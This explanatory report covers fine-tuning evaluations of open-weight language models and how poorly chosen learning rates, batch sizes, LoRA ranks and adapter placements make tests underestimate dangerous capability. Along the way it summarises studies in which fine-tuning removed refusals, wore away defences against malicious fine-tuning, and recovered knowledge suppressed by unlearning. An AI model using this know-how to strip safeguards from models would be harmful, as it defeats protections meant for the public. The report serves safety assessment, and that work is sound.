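# How hyperparameter choices can make fine-tuning tests underestimate a model's dangerous capability

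## Why assessors fine-tune models, and how a weak training run misleads them

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. People mostly use it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a general model to medical notes or to a language its developer neglected, but a malicious user can use it to remove a model's safety training or teach it a dangerous skill. Some AI companies, government institutes and academic groups therefore fine-tune open-weight models themselves to estimate how dangerous a model could become if misused. Their estimate depends on the training settings they choose, and poor settings can make a dangerous model look safe.

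### From the released model to what others can make of it

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that very little of this survives an open release. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When an update of GPT-4o turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

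A model that refuses every dangerous request on release day may stop refusing after an afternoon of training, so the behavior of the released version is at most a minor question. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to assess the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by OpenAI's own staff, calls studying only the released version a "key flaw". Adversarial fine-tuning before release was still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported it.

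In a fine-tuning test, the assessor chooses a dataset that resembles what an adversary would use, trains the model on it, evaluates the result on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and reports the score as an estimate of the worst case. The assessor stands in for the adversary. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this substitution as central, because the test bounds the risk only if the assessor is at least as capable as the adversary. A single release reaches several kinds of adversary at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish skilled developers with one machine and public tools, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources close to the original developer's.

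### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

If the fine-tuned model answers 80% of the test questions correctly, the assessor has shown that someone can train the model to reach that score. A score of 30% is much less conclusive, because the model may be unable to do better or the assessor may have trained it badly.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the highest performance it can reach, has gone as far as it could. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below what it could reach because of a fault in the assessor's method.

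For training settings the argument fits on one line. A configuration, c, is one full set of the settings that the assessor chooses. S(c) is the model's score after training with that configuration, and C is the set of all configurations open to an adversary. The assessor carries out n trials, each of them one training run followed by its evaluation. Then:

max { S(c₁), S(c₂), …, S(cₙ) } ≤ max { S(c) : c in C }

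The left side is what the assessor reports and the right side is what everyone wants to know. The inequality holds for any finite search, since the configurations on the left are a subset of those on the right. Another trial can raise the left side or leave it where it was, and never lowers it. Unfortunately the formula gives no hint of how wide the gap is. A search that found the true maximum and a search that missed it by 40 points can produce the same number. (How many trials make a wide gap unlikely is the subject of "How many trials and seeds a search needs".)

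Strictly, the inequality applies to true scores. Measured scores are noisy because the set of questions is finite, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so an assessor who runs forty trials and reports the best one may slightly overestimate the model's capability. Scoring the winning model again on fresh questions mostly corrects this, but there is no similar correction for a search that never came near a good configuration.

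Tse and colleagues write that tests which modify the weights provide "tighter upper bounds" on what an outsider could extract, which is true in a limited sense. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning usually drew out more suppressed knowledge than the best adversarial prompts. A fine-tuning score can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve, but better fine-tuning could exceed it.

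An assessor may not need to find the true maximum, because adversaries run finite searches too. Redwood Research takes roughly this view of human adversaries. It compares the labour and skill on each side, and a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. This comparison seems right, but it has limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers who hold the weights are in nearly the same position as evaluators, and Redwood Research concedes that no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving after the release. Casper and colleagues also note that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A hobbyist can try several learning rates at that price, so an assessor who tried only one has not outmatched the hobbyist, however large the assessor's team.

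The two possible errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A developer who overestimates the danger can hold a model back and release it openly later, but one who underestimates it cannot undo an open release. Readers of a safety report can trust a low score only as far as the report describes the search behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

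### What the assessor sets in a training run

A harmless example is enough to explain the vocabulary. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 0.6 billion weights, on 100,000 worked maths problems, then tested it on maths problems from two standard benchmarks.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each problem x the model reads the worked answer y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each correct token given everything before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

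L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here θ denotes the weights being trained and N the number of answer tokens. The loss is 0 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gives each one a probability of 0.5.

The gradient, g, is a list of slopes, one per weight, that records how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves the weights the other way:

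θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)

The learning rate, η, scales how far the weights move at each step. An example with a single weight shows why its size matters. Let the loss be 5θ², with its minimum at θ = 0, and start at θ = 1. The gradient is 10θ, so each step multiplies θ by (1 − 10η). With η = 0.1, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.001, it has covered less than two thirds of the distance after 100 steps. With η = 0.25, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before, so after ten steps the weight is about 58 units away. A language model has many millions of weights or more, and its loss curves differently along different directions, so practitioners usually find a good learning rate by trying several.

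Computing the gradient over all 100,000 problems for every step would be slow, so each step updates the weights once, using a small batch of problems. Lee and colleagues used a batch size of 64 in one of their set-ups. At that size, one pass through the dataset, called an epoch, takes 1,563 steps. A schedule sets how the learning rate changes over those steps. A common schedule starts with a warm-up, a short stretch in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and then lowers the rate slowly. Gradients can be erratic during the first few updates, and warm-up keeps those updates from moving the weights far in the wrong direction.

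The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above describes plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses both to set that weight's step. A learning rate that suits one optimiser can be useless with another. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. All the settings chosen by the person running the training, such as learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of epochs, are called hyperparameters.

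A larger choice is which weights may move at all. In full-weight training every weight of the model may change. This takes a great deal of memory, since an optimiser like Adam stores its running averages for every weight it trains. The usual economy is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added pair of matrices in each layer it adapts. If W is a frozen weight matrix and x its input, the layer's output becomes:

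h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them to the size of the output. B starts at zero and A at random values, also set by the seed, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before training. Together, A and B hold r × (inputs + outputs) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a layer 4,096 wide on both sides and a rank of 8. A and B then hold 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

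The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. Hu and colleagues say that under Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so they don't tune it. Two assessors can therefore report the same learning rate but train at quite different effective rates, because one set α to twice the other's value. To interpret the learning rate of a LoRA run, readers of a safety evaluation also need to know α and r.

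### How a run falls short

A run can teach the model too little because the learning rate was too low, the assessor stopped too early, or the adapter had too few trainable parameters for the task. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six published defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open-weight models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted three epochs, and they measured harmfulness at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished within 0.013 of the undefended version on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. An assessor who stopped near the beginning could have credited several of these defences with protection that more of the same training wore away. However, one defence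 kept harmfulness low on one model at every measurement, so a low score sometimes reflects the model rather than a weak training run.

Training can also be too aggressive. The loss may diverge, as in the toy case with η = 0.25, and leave a model that produces gibberish. Or training may succeed on its narrow target but damage the model's other abilities. Some of the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues recovered harmful behaviour only by reducing general capability, and they do not count it as a success for the attacker if the model loses its fluency or usefulness. Assessors therefore use a utility constraint, a rule that discards trials in which general ability falls too far. *TamperBench* (2026), for instance, counts a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken while its general capabilities largely survive. If U(c) is general ability after training and u is the lowest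 acceptable level, the assessor searches for the highest S(c) among configurations with U(c) ≥ u. The constraint is sensible, but it makes tuning more important. If the only learning rate in the search damages the model, the assessor discards the run and may conclude that the safeguard held, even though a lower rate would have removed it and left the model intact.

A training run can also fail because of an unlucky seed. Two runs with identical settings and different seeds can produce different results, and a single run doesn't show whether its seed was a lucky one. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier re-evaluation of two safeguards in which changes of seed, schedule or training software overturned the original conclusions. This is the hardest of the three failures to spot. A loss that is still falling at the last step suggests that the run was too short, and a loss that shoots upwards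 shows that the learning rate was too high, but an unlucky seed can leave an ordinary-looking loss curve.

Poor or scarce training data, missing tools and clumsy prompting can also keep scores below what a model is capable of, sometimes by more than poor hyperparameter choices do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers built better software around it, without any further training.

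### Removing refusals and raising capability

Fine-tuning tests with similar names measure two different things. If a model can do a task but refuses to, training only has to remove the refusal, whereas a model that can't do the task has to be taught the skill. Wallace and colleagues used a separate kind of training for each case, for reasons given in "OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss".

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures compliance and knowledge separately. Compliance is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model answers. Knowledge is scored on multiple-choice questions by checking which of the four option letters the model rates most probable, so it can be measured even if the model would refuse to answer. The two scores are multiplied to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". For example, a hypothetical model that knows 70%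 of the answers and complies 5% of the time would score 0.035. If its compliance rose to 95% and its knowledge stayed the same, it would score 0.665, which is nineteen times higher.

Removing refusals tends to be easier than teaching a new skill. "Do not refuse" is a simple rule, and Redwood Research observes that a model needs very few examples to learn it. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51. A wide range of learning rates would probably work on an ordinary model, and a narrower range on a model trained for tamper resistance, meaning that the safeguard is meant to survive changes to the weights. A new skill needs more data and more steps. It is also harder to tell when training has finished, because accuracy on hard problems could nearly always be a few points higher, while compliance has a clear limit of 100%.

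Some safeguards blur the distinction because they try to suppress knowledge as well as willingness. Che and colleagues worked with a Llama model that answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. ELM, one of several methods for "unlearning" a subject, lowered its score to 24%, about what guessing would achieve. The most effective of eleven attacks raised the score to 71%, so the model still had the knowledge. With another method, TAR, the same eleven attacks raised the score to no more than 36%, though the TAR models often struggled to write fluently. That 36% is only a lower bound on what the model could score, because a twelfth attack, or one of the eleven with better settings, might have raised it further.

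## Learning rate: ten LoRA methods retested with proper tuning

Research unrelated to safety provides some of the clearest evidence of how much one training setting can change a score. Since Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, dozens of groups have published modified versions, usually reporting that their version beats the original. Some of the reported gains are very large, such as 37.2% on commonsense questions for a variant called DoRA and a further 40% over DoRA for one called LoFT. Lee and colleagues, whose maths example appears above, investigated how much of these gains came from better methods and how much from learning rates that happened to suit the new method but not the old one. Safety assessors face the same question whenever they compare a defended model with an undefended one or report that an attack failed.

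### An audit of 64 papers

Lee and colleagues gathered 64 papers that proposed a LoRA variant and compared it with plain LoRA. Major conferences and journals had published 54 of them, and the other ten were preprints. For each paper, they checked whether the researchers had tuned plain LoRA, using a lenient standard that counted trying three learning rates as tuning. Only 18 papers (28%) met it, while the other 46 kept the rate fixed or tried only two values. Two papers tuned the batch size, and only one tuned both the learning rate and the batch size and also compared several ranks.

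Even the 18 may not have searched widely enough. Many papers gave only the best result, so a reader can't tell whether the best rate was at the edge of the range tested, in which case a wider search might have found a better one. The audit leaves out safety evaluations, so the 28% is not direct evidence about them. But an assessor who copies a learning rate from this literature is probably copying one that nobody tested against alternatives.

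### The retest

Lee and colleagues then ran plain LoRA and nine variants in the same set-up. Five of the variants change the starting values of the adapter matrices A and B. PiSSA fills them with the largest components of the frozen matrix W, MiLoRA with the smallest, and LoRA-GA with directions taken from an initial gradient. OLoRA uses a different decomposition of W, and Init[AB] makes both matrices random. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the adapter's structure, and LoFT changes the optimiser to make training more like full-weight training.

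The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the tasks were maths, commonsense questions, code and instruction-following. Each learning rate was about 1.78 times the one before, so four steps multiplied it by ten. For Qwen3-0.6B on maths, this gave 13 rates from 0.000002 to 0.002. Lee and colleagues kept α equal to r, so the adapter's multiplier was always 1. They ran all ten methods on Qwen (maths) and Gemma (commonsense questions), but only five on the Llama models. Each Qwen and Gemma score is an average of three runs, while the Llama scores come from single runs.

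When each method used its own best learning rate, the methods performed almost equally well. On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. For the five methods tested on the larger models, the gap between best and worst at rank 128 ranged from 0.43 points (Llama-2-7B on maths) to 1.81 (Llama-2-13B on maths). The gap was a little wider in some other settings, such as 2.65 points for Llama-2-7B on code at rank 32, where plain LoRA did best. The best learning rates differed widely. On Qwen, PiSSA's was 10 times lower than LoRA's, and OLoRA's and LoRA-GA's were about 18 times lower.

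Other groups have found much the same. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which kept to a single model size and rank, also concluded that well-tuned plain LoRA matches or beats most variants. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) contains a neat reversal, on the task of classifying texts after training on very few examples. At a shared base rate of 0.0002, plain LoRA scored 0.522 and LoRA+, a variant that trains B faster than A, scored 0.326. With each at its best setting, LoRA+ was slightly ahead, at 0.636 to 0.622. (LoRA+ also had the larger search, since the researchers tried several ratios between the two rates, so its small lead means little.)

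Not every variant ties with plain LoRA. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each component of an adapter its own learning rate, and reports that it beat plain LoRA across a wide range of overall rates. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, whose developers still measured a gain of about 2% after a thorough sweep. These gains matter little for a safety assessment, because a poor learning rate can reduce performance by much more than a couple of points.

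### One inherited rate against the peak

Suppose an assessor wants to know how good someone could make Gemma-3-1B at maths, and reuses one learning rate from an earlier project. The table shows the score the assessor would report for each method at three such rates, and the score a full sweep would have found. Each score is the percentage of test problems solved, as measured by Lee and colleagues at rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

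| Method | At 0.00002 | At 0.0002 | At 0.002 | Peak | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.12 | 17.54 | 13.33 | 20.46 | 0.00063 |
| DoRA | 9.19 | 17.66 | 13.53 | 20.82 | 0.00063 |
| Init[AB] | 9.15 | 17.89 | 13.97 | 20.98 | 0.00063 |
| MiLoRA | 11.25 | 19.56 | 13.65 | 20.03 | 0.00036 |
| PiSSA | 13.67 | 20.68 | 9.57 | 20.68 | 0.0002 |

An assessor who used plain LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002 would report a score of 9.12%, less than half of what the same model, data and method can reach. Using PiSSA at that rate, the assessor would report 13.67%, about 50% higher than LoRA. At 0.002, LoRA appears to be well ahead. When each method uses its best learning rate, their scores differ by 0.22 percentage points.

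Repeating the run at the same learning rate wouldn't have exposed the problem. At 0.00002, the standard deviation across the three runs was below 0.4 points for every method in the table, so the assessor could have published a badly wrong number with a small error bar.

On Qwen3-0.6B, with the same data, rank and batch size, a learning rate of 0.00002 barely lowers LoRA's score, which is 48.37% against a peak of 49.60%. The score stays within 1.3 points of the peak at every rate from 0.00002 to 0.00036, an 18-fold range. On Gemma, only a threefold range comes within a point of the peak. An assessor who had checked the 0.00002 rate carefully on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have lost more than half the score.

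Below the best rate, the score tends to fall gradually, but above it the score can drop abruptly. Llama-2-7B with plain LoRA, at rank 128 and a batch size of 128, solved 35.66% of the maths problems at a learning rate of 0.00063 and none at 0.0011, the next rate tested. These are single runs, so the exact rate at which the score collapses is uncertain. Someone whose run has just collapsed will naturally pick a much lower rate next time, but at 0.00002 this model scored only 22.69%.

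Learning rates that are too low are also harder to notice from the model's answers than rates that are too high. Lee and colleagues print Gemma's attempts at one randomly chosen problem, which asks how many groups of three boys and two girls can be formed from eight boys and six girls (the answer is 840). After LoRA training at the five lowest rates, the model reasoned in clear sentences but answered 16, 8, 105, 36 and 56, which look just like the mistakes of a model that can't do combinatorics. At the next three rates it answered 840, and from 0.002 upwards it produced repetitive gibberish, an obvious sign of a broken run.

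This experiment doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a test of dangerous capability. The tasks are harmless, the largest model has 13 billion weights, and all four models are base models with no safety training, so they had no refusals or other safeguards for fine-tuning to remove. Lee and colleagues also scored only the target task. A utility constraint might rule out the highest-scoring learning rate because it harms performance on other tasks, and testers would then need a different rate.

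Some tasks are much less sensitive to learning rate than maths is. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to follow instructions, plain LoRA stayed within 1.6 points of its 28.20% peak at every rate they tried from 0.000002 to 0.00063, but dropped to 15.30% at 0.002. This fits the guess that training a model to change its manner works across a wider range of rates than teaching it a new skill, though one small model is weak evidence. A task closer to safety work was more sensitive. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used LoRA to train a model to judge whether prompts are safe. Halving the preset rate raised the score by 1.67 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 5.82.

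### Why the best rate moves

The one-weight example in the previous section provides most of the explanation. Its loss is ½λθ², where θ is the weight and λ is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is λθ, so each step at learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ). The weight reaches the minimum in one step if η = 1/λ, and it moves further away with every step if η is above 2/λ. In that example λ was 10, so a learning rate of 0.1 reached the minimum in one step, while 0.25 was above the limit of 0.2 and diverged.

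When a model has more than one weight, the same learning rate applies to directions of very different curvature. Take two weights, a and b, with the loss ½(100a² + b²), and start both at 1. The steep direction, a, has a curvature of 100, so any rate above 0.02 makes it diverge. At a rate of 0.01, a reaches its minimum in one step, while b shrinks by only 1% per step and has covered 63% of the distance to its minimum after 100 steps. If the assessor lowers the rate to 0.001, b covers less than 10% of the distance in 100 steps. At 0.021, a is more than 13,000 units from its minimum after 100 steps. The steepest direction therefore limits how high the rate can be, and a rate far below that limit leaves most of the learning in the shallow directions undone when training stops.

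A model has a curvature for every direction in which its weights can move. The Hessian is the table that holds this information: for each pair of weights, it records how fast the slope along one changes as the other moves. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply. The classical rule is that the best learning rate, η*, varies inversely with it:

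η* ∝ 1/λmax

The LoRA variants have different best learning rates partly because the loss has different curvature at their starting points. The adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, so the effect of a small change to A is multiplied by B. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so changing A has no effect at first. PiSSA starts with large numbers in both matrices, so the same change moves the output much further and the loss curves more sharply.

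Lee and colleagues estimated the adapters' curvature (λmax) at the start of training, layer by layer, from 500 training examples. In one set of matrices on Qwen, PiSSA's curvature was typically about 10 times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. MiLoRA and Init[AB] had about twice LoRA's curvature, and their best rates were 3.2 and 1.8 times lower. The match was much worse for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but best rates only about 18 times lower. DoRA starts from the same point as plain LoRA, so measuring curvature at the start can't distinguish them.

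The estimate is loose partly because the formula describes plain gradient descent, whereas Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Changing the optimiser also changes the best learning rate (see "Long training at one learning rate: the Deep Ignorance models"). In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) also object that a single measurement at the start misses changes in curvature during training. Still, the estimate takes about ten minutes per layer on a single graphics processor, so it is a quick way to decide where to start a sweep.

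For safety testing, the most important point is probably that the best learning rate depends on where fine-tuning starts. A safeguard trained into the weights changes that starting point, so the best rate for attacking the defended model may well differ from the best rate for the undefended one. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. If the rates do differ, an assessor who tunes the rate on the undefended model and reuses it on the defended one will tend to overrate the safeguard.

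### Learning rate against batch size

A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, which makes each step less erratic, but it also leaves fewer steps in an epoch. With 100,000 examples, an epoch has 6,250 steps at a batch size of 16 and 782 at 128. Each step then has to change the weights more, and Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate for plain LoRA on Gemma rose 5.6-fold between those two batch sizes.

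Tuning the batch size doesn't make up for a poor learning rate. With PiSSA on Gemma at a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, the best of three batch sizes gave 16.1%. When Lee and colleagues fixed the batch size and tuned the learning rate, they got between 20.61% and 20.68% whichever batch size they used. They advise people with little computing power to fix a small or medium batch size and use that computing power to tune the learning rate.

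Lee and Lee, a separate team, think this understates the importance of batch size. They trained Llama-2-7B on the same kind of maths data at nine batch sizes, retuning the learning rate at each one, and still found that batch size alone could shift accuracy by more than 10%. PiSSA beat MiLoRA at large batch sizes and lost to it at small ones. The PiSSA paper had used larger batch sizes than the MiLoRA paper, which would explain why both claimed to win on the same benchmark. Plain LoRA beat both when trained at its own best batch size.

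The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds. Lee and colleagues mainly compared batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128, but in a further test they also saw the best achievable score decline from 256 upwards. At 512, one pass through 100,000 examples allows fewer than 200 updates. When Lee and Lee fixed the number of updates at 200 instead of the number of examples, larger batches did better, up to a point, so part of the penalty comes from too few updates. An assessor who picks a very large batch to use the hardware efficiently can therefore lose accuracy that tuning the learning rate will not recover. Within the ordinary range of batch sizes, most of the tuning effort is best spent on the learning rate.

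To save money, Lee and Lee also suggest choosing the batch size on a smaller model with a lower rank, using the full dataset. In their tests, the effect of batch size hardly changed between the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, or between ranks of 32 and 256, but it did change with the size of the dataset. This shortcut is only for the batch size, because a learning rate that works well on one model can work badly on another, as the gap between Qwen and Gemma shows.

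### Rank and length of training

A higher rank gives the adapter more parameters to train, and Lee and colleagues found that the best achievable score generally rose with rank. But the best learning rate fell as rank rose, so an assessor who raises the rank without lowering the rate can see the score drop instead. On Llama-2-7B with a batch size of 16, plain LoRA at rank 8 did best at a learning rate of 0.00063, where it solved 32.94% of the maths problems. At rank 128, it solved only 27.41% at the same rate, but 35.91% at a rate of 0.0002. Lee and colleagues suspect that fixed learning rates partly explain why several earlier papers saw no steady benefit from higher ranks.

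There is some theory on how far the rate should fall. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), if the adapter's multiplier α/r stays at 1, the best rate varies with the inverse square root of the rank:

η* ∝ 1/√r

Quadrupling the rank then halves the best learning rate. Between ranks 4 and 256, the formula predicts an eightfold fall. Lee and colleagues measured a 5.6-fold fall on Gemma, which matches the prediction to within one step of their learning-rate grid. The correct adjustment depends on how the assessor sets α. If the assessor instead keeps α fixed while raising the rank, the multiplier shrinks as 1/r and the best rate should stay the same. Full-weight training has its own best rate, covered in "Low-rank adapters against full-weight training".

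Training for longer, on more examples or for a second and third epoch, also raised scores and changed the best learning rate little. When Lee and colleagues increased the maths data for Gemma from 5,000 examples to 395,000, the best rate fell by a factor of only 3.1. An assessor planning an expensive run can therefore sweep the learning rate on a small part of the data first, then try the best rate and a few lower ones at full length.

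## Low-rank adapters against full-weight training

LoRA appeals to assessors because it needs much less memory than full-weight training. An adversary with more hardware may train every weight instead, so the assessor needs to know whether LoRA lowers the score. It usually lowers the score only slightly if the assessor tunes the learning rate for LoRA and gives the adapter enough trainable parameters, but the drop can be large when training has to teach the model a large body of new knowledge.

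### The 2024 case against LoRA

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full-weight training by training Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. They used continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (Python files or mathematical web pages), and instruction tuning, on questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths). They swept the learning rate separately for LoRA and full-weight training, so they avoided the fault that Lee and colleagues later found in most papers on LoRA variants. The table gives the best percentage of test problems solved, with LoRA at the highest rank they tried.

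| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, LoRA fell clearly short, and the gap widened as the data grew. On code, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly what full-weight training had reached with 4 billion. In instruction tuning the methods almost tied, but only because the rank was so high. After four epochs of code instruction tuning, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Those are ordinary ranks, and an assessor who used rank 16 would have reported 36% for a model that could reach 50%. (The tie on code is also a little generous to LoRA. In a more sensitive test that allowed repeated attempts at each problem, full-weight training stayed ahead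 up to about 64 attempts.)

To find the reason, Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and measured the rank needed to reproduce 90% of the variation in the difference. In continued pretraining on code, that rank was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They add that a good low-rank solution might still exist, since they showed only that full-weight training doesn't usually produce one.

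LoRA also damaged the model's other abilities less. After instruction tuning on code, the fully trained model averaged 41.4% on three general benchmarks, while the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. After training on maths, however, rank-256 LoRA caused nearly as much forgetting as full-weight training. An assessor who applies a utility constraint may therefore have to reject the full-weight run with the highest target score.

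### Placement, capacity and learning rate

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, sets out conditions under which the shortfall disappears. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each. High-rank LoRA and full-weight training had nearly the same loss throughout. Lower-rank LoRA kept up for a while and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed.

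One condition concerns where the adapters go. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and a larger feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters did much worse than feed-forward ones, and that adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward blocks alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion trainable parameters learned more than a rank-256 attention adapter with 0.25 billion, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. Biderman and colleagues had seen the same pattern on code. An assessor who adapts only the attention matrices can therefore understate capability even at a high rank.

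The adapter also needs enough capacity for the dataset. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* offers a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many trainable numbers as the dataset has completion tokens, meaning the tokens the model learns to produce. The 2024 experiments partly support this rule. With adapters on every matrix, Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million trainable numbers per unit of rank, which makes 40 million at rank 16, 160 million at rank 64 and 640 million at rank 256. All of these are far below the 20 billion tokens of raw text, and rank 16 is also too small for the 73 million tokens of code instruction data. LoRA fell short in those cases, as the rule predicts. But rank 64 meets the rule for the code instruction data, and LoRA was still 8 points behind there, so meeting the rule doesn't guarantee that LoRA will match full-weight training.

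Some kinds of training need very little capacity. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides about one bit of information. Its maths run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million trainable parameters, matched full-weight training. The 51 examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used to remove refusals should also fit easily into a very small adapter, which suggests that LoRA's limited capacity is rarely a problem for that kind of test.

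Batch size can matter too. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance worsened more than full-weight training's as batch size increased, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so an assessor can avoid this problem by keeping the batch small.

The last condition is a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times the best full-weight rate, and warns in its primer that people often switch to LoRA, keep their old rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. In the Gemma results in the previous section, plain LoRA lost more than half its score at 0.00002, an ordinary rate for full-weight training. That loss is larger than any difference between the two methods in the 2024 table.

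### Full-weight training wins 72 times, narrowly

In September 2026, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge published a larger comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on four datasets from business customers. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples, and the LoRA runs used rank-64 adapters on all the linear layers. With two batch sizes, this gave 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 matched pairs. They compared the best validation loss (the loss on examples held out of training) that each method reached across the learning rates they tried.

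Full-weight training equalled or beat LoRA in all 72 pairs. Chance would hardly produce such a result, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small. If L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, the share of the full-weight improvement that LoRA recovers is:

R = (L₀ − L_LoRA) / (L₀ − L_full)

For example, if full-weight training cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.50 and LoRA cuts it to 0.51, R is 98%. The median R across the 72 pairs was also 98%, and the medians for individual models ranged from 97% to 99%. At fixed default settings, the average gap in loss between the two methods shrank from 0.008 nats for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. (Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm.) A gap of 0.003 nats means the full-weight model gives each correct token about 0.3% more probability on average.

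LoRA's main advantage over full-weight training is that it uses less memory, which allows an assessor to run a tuning search on fewer or cheaper processors. It saves less time than people often assume, because it still runs the whole model forwards and backwards. It skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which Thinking Machines puts at about a third of the arithmetic. O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for both methods.

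### A rule for choosing the rate

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a formula, adapted from Thinking Machines, that predicts the best learning rate from a model's size:

η = C × M × (2000/H)^(p+q)

H is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. C is a base learning rate, p determines how the best rate changes with model size, and M and q adjust the result for LoRA. For full-weight training, M is 1 and q is 0. They judged each version of the formula by how much its recommended rates would increase the loss, rather than fitting it to the best rate in each experiment, because neighbouring rates often give nearly the same loss.

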